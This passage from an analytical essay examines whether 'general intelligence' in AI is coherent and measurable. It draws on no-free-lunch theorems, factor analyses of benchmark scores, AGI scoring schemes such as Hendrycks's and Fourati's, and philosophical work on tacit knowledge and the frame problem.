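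In ordinary use, "general" usually means covering a wide range. A general store sells many kinds of goods, but not every kind. If general intelligence means the ability to do, or learn to do, a wide range of tasks, then people can have it without being universally intelligent or able to learn everything computable.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues also rely on a mathematical result. They say that definitions of AGI that claim true generality conflict with the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and others proved in several forms in the 1990s. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, give a simple version. Take a finite set of cases and a finite set $Y$ of possible labels, and assume that every way of labelling the cases is equally likely. A learner sees the true labels of some cases and guesses the rest. On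 average, the share of its guesses that are wrong is

$$\frac{|Y|-1}{|Y|},$$

where $|Y|$ is the number of labels. This holds for every learner and for every choice of which cases to reveal. With two labels, yes and no, the average error is one half.

For example, suppose a hidden rule gives a yes or a no to each of three points, A, B and C. The learner finds out that A is a yes, which leaves four of the eight possible rules, and has to guess B and C. The table shows the share of wrong guesses for three learners.

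| True values of B and C | Guesses yes, yes | Guesses no, no | Guesses yes, no |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| yes, no | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| no, yes | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| no, no | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| **Average** | **1/2** | **1/2** | **1/2** |

Guessing "no, yes" also averages one half, and so does tossing a coin. If A had been a no, the same four possibilities would remain for B and C, so every learner averages one half over all eight rules. Learning A ruled out half of the rules, but the remaining rules were still evenly split on B and on C.

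More feedback would not help. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, imagine someone who predicts each morning whether her oatmeal will be tasty, then eats it and finds out. Over three days there are eight possible histories and 128 possible methods of prediction. Every method makes no errors in one history, one error in three histories, two errors in another three, and three errors in the last. Its average error rate across the eight histories is again one half, even though she gets immediate and accurate feedback on every guess.

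### Breaking the tie

The result changes if some rules are more likely than others. Call a rule simple if it gives the same answer at all three points, and suppose that each of the two simple rules is three times as likely as each of the other six. After the learner sees that A is a yes, "yes everywhere" has a weight of 3 and the other three remaining rules have a weight of 1 each. The learner that guesses "yes, yes" now has an average error of

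$$\frac{3 \times 0 + 1 \times \tfrac{1}{2} + 1 \times \tfrac{1}{2} + 1 \times 1}{6} = \frac{1}{3}.$$

The learner that guesses "no, no" has an average error of 2/3, and the one that guesses "yes, no" stays at 1/2. The best approach is now to assume that B and C will be like A.

Lattimore and Hutter point out that unequal weights don't always break the tie. Suppose that only rules with an even number of yeses can occur, and that these are equally likely. If A is a yes, exactly one of B and C is also a yes, and either is equally likely. The learners that guess "yes, yes" and "no, no" always get one point wrong. The one that guesses "yes, no" gets both right half the time and both wrong the other half. All of them still average one half. The rules share a strict pattern, but knowing it doesn't help a learner who has seen only one point.

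### What the theorem proves

The theorem's conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that all rules are equally likely. Lattimore and Hutter observe that under this assumption, a thousand years of blue skies would give no reason to expect a blue sky tomorrow. Sterkenburg and Grünwald say this amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, so it is not surprising that all learners are equally good.

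They think a weaker claim still holds without that assumption. Any learner that goes from data to conclusions by a fixed procedure does badly in some situation where another learner does well. If A is the only yes, the learner that guesses "yes, yes" gets both remaining points wrong, while the one that guesses "no, no" gets both right. So no such learner is best everywhere, and each needs an *inductive bias*, a tendency to expect some patterns more than others.

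This rules out a universal learner, as Hassabis had already conceded for finite systems, but not a learner that does well on every task people care about. The theorem also gives specialists no advantage, because a specialist also averages one half if all rules are equally likely. Specialists do better in practice because the problems they face have patterns, and a generalist can use patterns too.

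Sterkenburg and Grünwald add that many standard methods take as input both data and a model, which is a set of assumptions chosen for the problem. A statistician might use the same method to fit a straight line to one set of measurements and a curve to another. The method is general because its bias comes from the model and is specific to each problem, though somebody still has to choose that model.

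Wolpert thinks that anyone who prefers one learner to another has to make an assumption about the world, though he does not claim that all learners do equally well in practice. His example, in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020), is cross-validation, in which a researcher tests several candidate methods on data kept back from training and picks the best. Without some assumption about which problems are likely, he says, picking the worst would work just as well. In *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction* (Wolpert, 2021), he argues that, loosely speaking, there are "as many priors" (ways of weighting the possible problems) that favour one learner over another as the reverse.

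For example, with the three points, we could triple the weights of the two rules in which B and C both differ from A, instead of the weights of the two simple rules. The learner that guesses "no, no" would then have an average error of 1/3, and the one that guesses "yes, yes" would have 2/3. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that counting priors this way treats them all as equally important, which repeats the original assumption at a higher level. They think Wolpert has to justify it. This seems right, but anyone who claims that simple rules are more likely has to justify that too.

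### Is the world simple enough?

Lattimore and Hutter give simple rules more weight because scientists similarly prefer the simpler of two theories that fit the evidence. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, as Legg and Hutter do. They prove that, with these weights, some learner has an average error below one half when the set of cases is large enough. They call this result "extremely weak". It requires the learner to see all but a fixed number of the cases, and it doesn't establish how far below one half the error falls.

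They also describe a learner that always picks the simplest rule consistent with what it has seen. Suppose there are sixteen cases, numbered in binary from 0000 to 1111, and the true label of each is its first digit. If the learner sees only the first eight, which are all labelled 0, it will probably conclude that every label is 0 and get the other eight wrong. If it sees cases picked at random, it will probably find the true rule.

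Goldblum and colleagues looked for evidence that real problems are simple in the relevant way. They found that neural networks could compress the labels in most of the datasets they tried, which would be almost impossible if the labels were random. They also converted tables of data about subjects such as airline delays and advert clicks into images, and trained a small vision network on them. The tables lacked the spatial structure of photographs, but the network still learned to predict the labels well.

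Goldblum and colleagues then tested whether language models assign higher probability to simple patterns. They generated number sequences from short arithmetic formulas and measured the probability that versions of GPT-3 gave to each. The probability fell exponentially as the formulas became more complicated, and the larger versions favoured simple sequences more strongly. Even untrained GPT-2 models, with randomly set parameters, gave higher probability to repetitive sequences. The researchers conclude that one learner can do well across very different fields because the data tend to be simple and the networks favour simple patterns.

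This is good evidence against using the no-free-lunch theorem to show that every field needs its own kind of learner, but weaker evidence that the same approach would work for everything people care about. Researchers tend to build datasets for questions they expect data to answer, so the available datasets may be simpler than the world in general. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) appeals to experience more broadly, objecting that the theorem would make general intelligence futile when experience suggests otherwise. LeCun would presumably reply that this experience is the illusion he criticises.

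### Simple on which machine?

Simplicity, like Legg and Hutter's measure, depends on the choice of reference machine. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that this choice matters a lot in small examples, though they expect its effect to disappear with more than about a thousand cases on any natural machine. In the example with three points, a language in which "yes, no, no" had the shortest program would favour the learner that guesses "no, no".

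The choice of machine is a limited problem for pure prediction. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, explain that when an ideal learner predicts a sequence that some program could produce, changing the machine adds at most a constant to the bound on its mistakes. The learner sees the right answer after every guess, so it eventually corrects for a bad starting assumption.

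"Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" proves that there is no similar guarantee for a learner that has to act. Its example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that weights environments by simplicity and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. The paper constructs a machine on which AIXI gives a high probability to a world that permanently stops giving reward if AIXI departs from a particular policy. As long as the policy seems likely to bring a reasonable reward, AIXI follows it and never finds out whether the punishment was real. If the policy predicts only every third digit of a sequence correctly, AIXI will do worse than guessing by coin toss. On other machines, doing nothing gets close to the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence.

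Leike and Hutter regard these machines as unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural one. One could require that short programs be able to translate between the machine and a standard computer, but choosing the standard computer raises the same question.

Simplicity is therefore a much less reliable guide when outcomes are unobserved. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether she was right, but the grants officer gets no results from the projects she rejects. She could reason perfectly from everything she had seen and still keep a mistaken belief about them.

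### The argument from finite resources

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that if a system spreads a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks, the share for each task approaches zero, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks will do better at them. They present this as a restatement of the no-free-lunch theorem, but it is a separate argument. The theorem would hold even for a learner with unlimited energy, and energy would still have to be divided in a world where every rule was simple.

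The argument works against the claim that a system could be very good at everything computable. Goldfeder and colleagues also use it to reject Legg and Hutter's definition as infeasible, which is less convincing. Legg and Hutter's formula gives every agent a score without requiring any of them to succeed everywhere, so it can be a useful measure even if no agent can do so.

When the set of tasks is finite, how many a learner can master in a limited time depends heavily on how much they have in common. Suppose, with invented figures, that many office jobs take seven hours each to learn, and that six of those hours cover material all the jobs share. In twenty hours, a learner that carries nothing over between jobs can learn only two, while one that carries over everything they share can learn fourteen. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help when they have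 a common structure, but note that it can also cause *negative transfer*, where learning one task makes a system worse at another. How often each happens is an empirical question that can't be settled just by pointing out that resources are finite.

A specialist could still spend all twenty hours learning one job and would probably do it better. Goldfeder and colleagues cite AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, and doubt that a system that could also fold laundry would match it. LeCun says the models that work well for proteins are specialised, though he hopes for more generic ones in future. But a system can be general without matching specialists at every task, just as a decathlete can be good at ten events and still usually lose to a specialist sprinter over 100 metres.

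Goldfeder and colleagues make an exception for systems that are specialised internally, such as large models that send each input to a few of their many sub-networks. From the outside, though, such a model is a single system that can do many things, much as a hospital full of specialists can treat many illnesses. If internal specialists are allowed, the question becomes how to build a general system rather than whether one is possible.

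Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that "doing anything" largely consists of planning and making decisions under uncertainty. In the worst cases, planning problems take too long for any real computer to solve. A specialist can avoid many of these cases by limiting the situations it handles. But as they recognise, a worst-case result doesn't show that ordinary problems are too hard. A general planner could also settle for rough answers to the hardest problems, as people do.

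### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to pursue Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) instead of AGI. They define SAI as intelligence that is "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do" and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They measure it by how quickly a system learns new skills. They acknowledge that this is close to Chollet's definition, but they refuse to call SAI general and don't want to measure progress mainly against people.

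They set three tests for a definition. It must be *feasible*, meaning the goal is possible in theory. It must be *internally consistent*, so a definition that claims generality must describe something truly general. It must also be *assessable*, with a clear way to measure progress. They conclude that every existing definition they examine fails at least one test. Their list includes OpenAI's phrase about outperforming humans at most economically valuable work twice, once under OpenAI's name and once credited to DeepMind researchers. They reject it as inconsistent in one entry and as unassessable in the other, though they say that a definition can fail for several reasons.

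SAI is plausibly feasible, because a system that learns skills when it needs them doesn't have to master everything in advance and could drop an old skill to make room for a new one. It avoids the no-free-lunch theorem because it covers only tasks that humans can do or would find useful, and definitions modelled on people avoid it in much the same way. Learning skills as needed doesn't get around the theorem, which applies to learning itself. Goldfeder and colleagues suggest that SAI might come from training systems to predict missing parts of their data and to model how the world works, but they don't show that these methods would be enough.

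SAI passes the consistency test partly because it doesn't use the word "general". OpenAI could do the same by renaming its goal. Goldfeder and colleagues also describe SAI inconsistently. Their formal definition covers "any task humans can do", while their abstract says "anything important that we can do". Humans can balance a spoon on their nose, but few people would call that important. A system that couldn't learn to do it would fail the formal definition but could still satisfy the abstract.

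The assessability test is the hardest for SAI to pass. Testers can measure how quickly a system learns one task, but to compare systems overall they have to decide which tasks count and how much. Goldfeder and colleagues admit they haven't defined usefulness or importance. They mention economic value and agreement in society as possibilities, and say the choice is largely separate from their argument.

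But Majumdar's point about the choice of tasks and weights applies to SAI as much as to AGI. Suppose one system learns bookkeeping in an hour and nursing in a hundred hours, and another takes twenty hours to learn each. The first is faster on average only if bookkeeping gets more than about 81% of the weight. Measuring how fast a system learns every important task would also require an ever-growing set of benchmarks, which is Goldfeder and colleagues' complaint about definitions based on performance.

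Measuring how fast a system learns also requires a way to tell when it has learned. In chess, testers can stop timing when the system beats a chosen opponent, but they would have no similar check for a program learning to do the grants officer's job.

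## Do the abilities of people and AI models form one quantity?

The choice of tasks matters less if whoever does well on one task tends to do well on the others, because then most ways of weighting the tasks give a similar ranking. People's abilities are correlated in this way. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who scored well on one kind of mental test tended to score well on other kinds. He proposed that a single quantity influenced all the scores, which he called *g*, for general intelligence.

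*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) summarises the research since then. A single factor, *g*, typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in people's scores on a set of tests. Researchers who built different sets of tests, apparently measuring different abilities, got versions of *g* that agreed almost perfectly. A person's *g* also predicts how well they do in education and at work. Most psychologists accept these correlations but disagree about what causes them.

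### What a common factor is

A correlation of 1 between two tests means that a person's score on one fixes their score on the other, with higher scores going together. A correlation of 0 means that the scores have no such tendency to rise or fall together. Suppose, with invented figures, that a large group of people take three tests:

| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
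| Arithmetic | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Puzzles | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Factor analysis looks for a small number of hidden quantities that would produce such a table, and one is enough here. If every score were the sum of a general ability and a skill specific to that test, and both varied equally from person to person, every pair of tests would have a correlation of exactly 0.5.

A related method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted total of the scores that captures the most variation. In this example, the best total weights the three tests equally and captures 67% of the variation. It would capture 33% if the tests were unrelated and 100% if they were perfectly correlated.

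### Other ways to get the same table

Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that tests could correlate without any general ability if they drew on overlapping sets of mental processes. Suppose that vocabulary depends equally on memory and concentration, arithmetic on concentration and speed, and puzzles on speed and memory. Suppose also that these three processes are unrelated to each other. Any two tests then share one of their two processes, so their correlation is 0.5. This gives the same table of correlations, although no process affects all three tests.

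Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006 that abilities help each other to grow. For example, a child with a large vocabulary can more easily follow an arithmetic lesson. In a much simplified version of their model, three abilities start out uncorrelated, and each grows by a quarter of the starting level of each of the other two. The correlation between the final levels of any two abilities is again exactly 0.5.

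The table therefore can't establish which account is right. It shows that a single score is a good summary, but a summary needn't be a cause, just as a consumer price index summarises prices without making them rise.

The difference matters for teaching. If a general ability exists and a teacher can raise it, all three scores will go up. On Thomson's account, better concentration would help with vocabulary and arithmetic but not with puzzles. To find out which account is right, someone would have to train one ability and test the others.

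### Common factors in AI models

Researchers have applied the same methods to AI models, treating each model as a test-taker. The early results conflicted. Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three factors using 29 models and 27 tasks, while Ilić and Gignac (2024), using 591 models and 12 tests, found one dominant factor that accounted for about 66% of the variation. Zhu notes in *One Capability or Many?* (2026) that the number of factors found depends as much on the rule for deciding when to stop looking for more as on the data.

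Newer studies mostly find one large factor. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) analysed thousands of freely available models on 19 kinds of reasoning problem. Krakauer collected published scores on five well-known tests. Zhu and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) both used scores from the company Artificial Analysis, so their results are not fully independent.

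| Study | Models | Tests | Variation captured by the largest factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% of the variation the tests share |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |

Zhu counted the same model separately at each reasoning setting. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar figure for the largest factor, almost 70%, but finds up to three factors larger than chance would produce.

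Zhu also used a single score to predict how models would do on four tests that imitate paid work. For each test, the score was a model's average on the other eleven tests. It explained 77% of the variation among models left out of the fitting, and using three factors raised this only to 81%. The average included the other work-like tests, so this doesn't show that academic tests alone would have predicted as well.

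### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models, and found a median correlation of 0.73 between their rankings of the models. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories. Epoch gives this agreement as the reason for its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number per model.

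The method, from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), places each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty on one scale. A model whose capability is far below a benchmark's difficulty should score close to zero. As capability increases, the expected score rises fastest when capability is close to the difficulty, then levels off near the maximum. This lets Epoch compare an old model with a new one even if they were tested on different benchmarks, provided that results from other models link those benchmarks.

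The units are partly conventional. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which fixes the rest of the scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where the size of a point also depends on modelling assumptions. So a rise from 150 to 170 equals the rise from 130 to 150 on Epoch's scale, but it needn't be as large an improvement in any other sense.

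The index assumes a single scale. Epoch AI checked that assumption in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which describes one large component and a second that is barely distinguishable from noise. Models that score high on the second, named "Claudiness" after Anthropic's Claude models, are good at tasks that require a series of actions but bad at vision and perhaps at mathematics.

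### Size, date and shared data

Among children aged five to fifteen, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because older children have bigger feet and know more words. The correlation largely disappears among children of the same age. Correlations between AI models' abilities could arise in a similar way, since newer and larger models tend to be better at almost everything. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering a long period will show higher correlations for this reason.

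Several researchers have tried to remove this effect. When Kearns adjusted for the number of parameters in each model, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48. When Krakauer adjusted for release date, the largest component's share fell from 90% to 77%. Zhu made a similar adjustment, and the largest factor's share of the common variation fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the data were also compatible with no fall. Size and date seem to explain part of the common factor, though a lot of it remains.

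Kearns goes further and argues that the dominant factor is a stand-in for the size of the AI models. When he added size to his statistical model and rescaled the scores to allow for guessing and for the limits at 0% and 100%, that factor was replaced by several smaller ones, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the common variation. Rescaling alone produced almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), which suggests that the rescaling broke up the factor, so the result is weak evidence about size.

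Even the part that remains needn't come from a single ability. Krakauer points out that most language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and that developers try to improve their models' scores on the main benchmarks. A company that buys better data or does more training could raise its model's scores on every test. This explanation is closer to Thomson's account than to Spearman's, because the tests would correlate through the many things that go into training. Kearns's models are also much more closely related than people in a psychological study usually are. The leaderboard he used had 4,576 models but only 64 basic designs.

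For some purposes, the cause doesn't matter. A company choosing a model can use the index to predict the model's scores on other tests. If more data and computing power improve every ability, developers can also make a model more capable overall without knowing whether one mechanism is responsible.

Krakauer thinks the common factor is now weakening as models specialise. In his data, the largest component accounted for 92% of the variation in scores on four tests for models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% for those released since September 2024. The earlier group had only eight models and the later one only four, so this is very weak evidence.

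He also found that when he removed the largest component, most of the remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, which he takes as a sign of specialisation. However, his five tests had almost equal weights in that component, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's average score from its scores. A model that is then above its average on some tests must be below it on others. With five equally weighted tests, this would make the average correlation about −0.25 whatever the models were like.

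### Similar rankings and uneven abilities

A model can be much better at some tasks than others even when there is a strong common factor across models. Suppose three models score 30, 60 and 90 on mathematics, and 1, 2 and 3 on remembering earlier conversations. The scores are perfectly correlated, so one factor explains all the variation, yet even the best model remembers almost nothing. If all three scored 0 on memory, a factor study would have to drop that test because the scores wouldn't vary.

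Finding such gaps requires a standard from outside the group of models. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a well-educated adult as that standard. It takes ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from over a century of factor analysis of human test scores. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 counts as AGI.

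| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Both models scored 0 on long-term memory storage, which means keeping new information from recent experience, such as the gist of a story. Developers often compensate by giving a model a long record to reread each time, but Hendrycks and colleagues say this fails for work that builds up over days or weeks. Newer models may do better, and the dispute over GPT-6 Astra's harness was partly about whether to count such aids.

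An uneven profile is a bigger problem for testing AI models than for testing people. An employer can safely assume that an applicant who knows calculus will remember tomorrow what she learns today. GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics, but the same assumption would have been wrong. *ADELE technical blog* adds that AI may need a different range of tests from people, just as children need different tests from adults.

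The total also depends on choices that the theory doesn't settle. Aguilera Briones notes that AI developers can't revise the list of abilities to suit themselves, but that whoever applies it still has to choose how to weight and combine the abilities. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that retains nothing can be generally intelligent, however many points it earns for speed. Hendrycks and colleagues also worry that a system could score 90% overall and still have a form of amnesia, so they recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

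### Penalising the weakest abilities

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, keeps a single number but makes weak abilities count for more. For scores $s_1$ to $s_n$, he uses the generalised mean

$$M_p = \left(\frac{s_1^{\,p} + s_2^{\,p} + \dots + s_n^{\,p}}{n}\right)^{1/p}.$$

When $p$ is 1, this is the ordinary average. As $p$ falls, the lowest scores pull the result down more. The formula doesn't work when $p$ is 0, so Fourati uses the $n$th root of the product of the $n$ scores instead. His final measure is the average of $M_p$ over all values of $p$ from −1 to 1.

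Here are three invented systems with the same ordinary average:

| System | Knowledge | Memory | Hearing | $p = 1$ | $p = 0$ | $p = -1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| B | 90 | 10 | 80 | 60 | 42 | 24 |
| C | 90 | 80 | 10 | 60 | 42 | 24 |

On Fourati's measure, GPT-4 falls from 27% to 7% and GPT-5 from 58% to 24%. (He used an earlier total for GPT-5, one point higher than the current figure.) He observes that the lower scores are closer to the models' results on two difficult reasoning tests. For example, a version of GPT-5 scored about 18% on ARC-AGI-2. But percentages on different tests have no fixed relation to each other, so the match could easily be a coincidence.

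The measure shows that B and C are less balanced than A, but it can't distinguish B from C. That difference matters enormously in many jobs. A grants officer could do her work very well without hearing, but not if she forgot every application overnight. A deaf adult with 0 on auditory processing and full marks on the other nine abilities would score 90% under Hendrycks and colleagues' method but only about 38% under Fourati's. It would be absurd to conclude that she lacked general intelligence. Fourati is probably right that some abilities are essential, but his formula treats all ten as essential.

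The treatment of zeros is also somewhat arbitrary. A score of zero for any ability would make the overall result zero whenever $p$ is 0 or less, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. GPT-5's result at $p = 0$ is 16%, but it would have been about 39% if he had given the model 1% for memory storage, even though a memory that poor would be hardly more useful than none.

### What an uneven profile leaves open

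These disagreements are about how to score a system that is still weak at something. Like the dispute over how to weight tasks, they disappear once a system gets full marks on everything, so an uneven profile doesn't make the goal incoherent. But "57% of the way to AGI" is a poor description of a system with an uneven profile, because two systems with that score could need very different improvements and be useful for different things.

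The profile also doesn't show whether developers have to work on each ability separately. GPT-5 beat GPT-4 on seven of the ten abilities, but the improvement was not entirely general. At least the gain in hearing required a new kind of input, because GPT-4 could not process sound at all. To find out how much the gains in other abilities contributed to one another, researchers would have to train one ability and test the rest, as they would with people.

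A test of judgement is harder to find in the battery. The closest may be one in which the system has to work out a hidden sorting rule from feedback on its answers. GPT-5 scored 0 on it, according to Fourati's breakdown. A later model could get full marks without being tested on choices like the grants officer's, where much of the feedback never arrives.

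## How much of human judgement rests on tacit knowledge and context?

People can often make a good decision without being able to explain fully how they made it. The grants officer might sense that an application promises more than its writers can deliver, yet struggle to list the signs. She would be relying on tacit knowledge. If most of her judgement is like this, developers can't program it from her instructions or assess it with a checklist. Whether a machine could learn it another way depends partly on why she can't explain it.

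### Knowing how

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing *how* to do something from knowing *that* something is true. He was arguing against the view that people act intelligently by first consulting a rule and then applying it. A person can also choose and apply a rule well or badly. If she had to consult a second rule to do that well, she would need a third rule for the second, and so on, and she would never act. Ryle concluded that people must be able to do some things without consulting rules, and that knowing *how* therefore comes logically before knowing *that*. Cisco's *Tacit Knowledge* illustrates this with children, who learn to ride bicycles without studying the physics of balance.

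Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". People can pick out a friend's face in a crowd, for example, but they usually can't say how. Such tasks are hard to automate because programmers can't easily write instructions for them when nobody can state the rules. The economist David Autor later called this difficulty "Polanyi's paradox".

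In *Mind over Machine* (1986), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart argued that people follow rules as beginners but mostly stop as they become experts. A learner driver changes gear at the speed her instructor taught her, while an experienced driver responds to the engine, the hill and the traffic without thinking about a rule. If the brothers are right, expert skill is more than the beginner's rules applied faster, and a programmer who asks experts for their rules may get ones they stopped using years ago.

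Dreyfus thought tacit knowledge limited what computers could do. *Rise of the Machine* (Lowney, 2026) says he claimed that they could never drive cars, because driving relies on skills that nobody can write down as explicit instructions. Driverless taxis now carry passengers through city traffic, so he was wrong about cars. He may still have been right that nobody can write down everything a driver knows, because much of the software in these cars learned from examples of driving.

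### Relational, somatic and collective knowledge

The sociologist Harry Collins thinks "tacit" covers several different obstacles, and in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* he says we have to divide tacit knowledge into relational, somatic and collective knowledge.

*Relational* tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could describe if someone made the effort, according to Chicago Reference's summary of Collins's 2010 book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*. People may leave it unsaid because they are keeping it secret or don't realise that anyone else needs it. In 1974 Collins described scientists trying to copy a new type of laser. None succeeded using published papers alone, and they needed contact with people who had already built one. A machine could acquire this kind of knowledge if developers asked the right questions or recorded people at work. For example, the grants officer could write down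 that a certain university pads its budgets, though she may never have done so.

*Somatic* tacit knowledge is physical skill that a person has but can't describe, such as how to balance on a bicycle. Collins thinks scientists could in principle describe it by studying the body. A robot can learn to balance without such a description, through reinforcement learning, because falling over provides quick and accurate feedback. Somatic knowledge is important for surgeons and plumbers, but much less so for someone who spends most of her day reading applications.

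*Collective* tacit knowledge consists of a group's language, norms and practices, such as how close to stand to a stranger in a queue. Taber (2013), in *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, explains that Collins locates this knowledge in society and sees individuals as parasites that feed on it. Collins calls it the "one real mystery left" (quoted in Knowledge Problem's *New Work on Tacit Knowledge*), because we can't describe it and don't know in detail how we acquire it. People seem to pick it up by taking part in the group, and they have to keep taking part because the norms change.

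Collins also predicted that computers would never drive through traffic to a destination, but for a different reason from Dreyfus. Lowney explains that Collins thought driving required social knowledge that no algorithm could capture. The success of driverless taxis suggests that a machine can acquire enough of this knowledge for a practical task without being a member of society. Language models are a better counterexample, because using a language fluently depends heavily on shared practice.

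Text is one way for a machine to pick up collective knowledge. In *Training AI will take longer than you think* (Wyclif's Dust, 2025), David Hugh-Jones observes that anyone who reads an internet forum develops an intuitive sense of its culture that they can't put into words. He thinks text probably misses much of the tacit knowledge involved in skilled physical work, negotiation, sales and management. Text can also be out of date. If a grants panel becomes more cautious after an expensive failure this year, an officer who attends its meetings will notice, but a model trained on last year's minutes won't.

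### The frame problem

Even if the officer could state everything she knows, she would still have to work out which parts matter for the application in front of her. That depends on context, meaning the facts, history and norms of the situation. AI researchers came across a version of this difficulty in 1969 and called it the *frame problem*.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains the original frame problem with two rules: painting an object changes its colour, and moving an object changes its position. Suppose a logic-based program starts with a red object in the house, paints it blue and moves it to the garden. The program can deduce that the object is in the garden, but not that it is still blue, because the rules leave open whether moving an object changes its colour. The programmer has to add that moving an object doesn't change its colour and that painting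 it doesn't change its position. With $M$ actions and $N$ properties, she may need almost $MN$ such statements, or nearly 100,000 for 100 actions and 1,000 properties.

Researchers have more or less solved this technical problem by writing programs that assume an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. This required new kinds of logic, because in classical logic a new fact can never cancel an earlier conclusion. A programmer who had assumed that moving an object never changes its colour could not simply add an exception for moving it into a pot of paint.

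Philosophers saw a harder problem in how a system knows which exceptions to look for. Suppose a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard. It has to update its belief about where the cup is, but not its beliefs about the teapot or the temperature of the room. If the cup held a spoon, the robot also has to update its belief about where the spoon is. The robot could check all its beliefs after every movement, but if it knew as much as a person does, this would take far too long.

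Checking only the relevant beliefs would be quicker, but what is relevant depends on the task. It matters that the robot can now fill the cup if it is making tea, or that the shelf where the cup stood is now clear if it is cleaning the cupboard. A programmer could list what is relevant in each context, but this leads to what Dreyfus called "a regress of contexts", because the robot would then have to recognise the context, and it could only do that by picking out the relevant features.

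The AI researcher Drew McDermott pointed out that people often miss consequences too, as novice chess players do, which is a good reason not to demand perfection from a robot. The philosopher Jerry Fodor replied that the robot still needs some way of deciding where to stop looking, and human mistakes don't explain how people decide. A fast search doesn't explain it either. A search engine can find every page that mentions both "banana" and "mandolin" in a fraction of a second, but someone first has to think of searching for those two words together.

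Fodor also held that anything could turn out to be relevant. For example, while reading an application for fieldwork, the grants officer might remember news of a border closure that would keep the researchers from their site, even though no application form would have a question about border closures.

The problem is most serious for systems that store their beliefs as sentences and reason from them by explicit rules. A language model can connect the application with the news report without such a rule, because it learned in training to calculate how much weight each piece of text should have in interpreting the others. This only partly solves the frame problem, because the report still has to be in the model's input or retained from training. If the model has to choose which of a million documents to fetch, it again needs a way to identify what might be relevant. The Stanford Encyclopedia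 of Philosophy notes that some philosophers think the problem also arises for neural networks.

### Reckoning and judgement

The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith accepted that neural networks handle unstated details well, but denied that they have judgement. In *Reckoning and Judgment*, he used "reckoning" for the calculating kind of intelligence that computers excel at, and applied the word to deep learning as well as to older programs.

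In *What's Still Lacking in Artificial Intelligence* (Scientific American, 2019), Smith argued that early AI programs took a fixed set of objects and properties for granted, but the world does not come already divided up. People divide it in ways that depend on their interests, culture and projects. He thought deep learning worked better because it keeps far more detail. A network that classifies an X-ray as lung cancer can also capture the density and shape of the tumour, which may matter for treatment.

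Smith argues that judgement also requires noticing when one's own description of a situation is wrong. If he seemed to see his coffee cup leap two inches into the air, he would suspect that he had blinked or that someone had jostled the desk, because he knows that cups don't do that. He also imagines a child who allows a catastrophe to happen and then protests, "But I did everything you said!" He argues that we entrust childcare to adults because no list of instructions can include everything that might matter.

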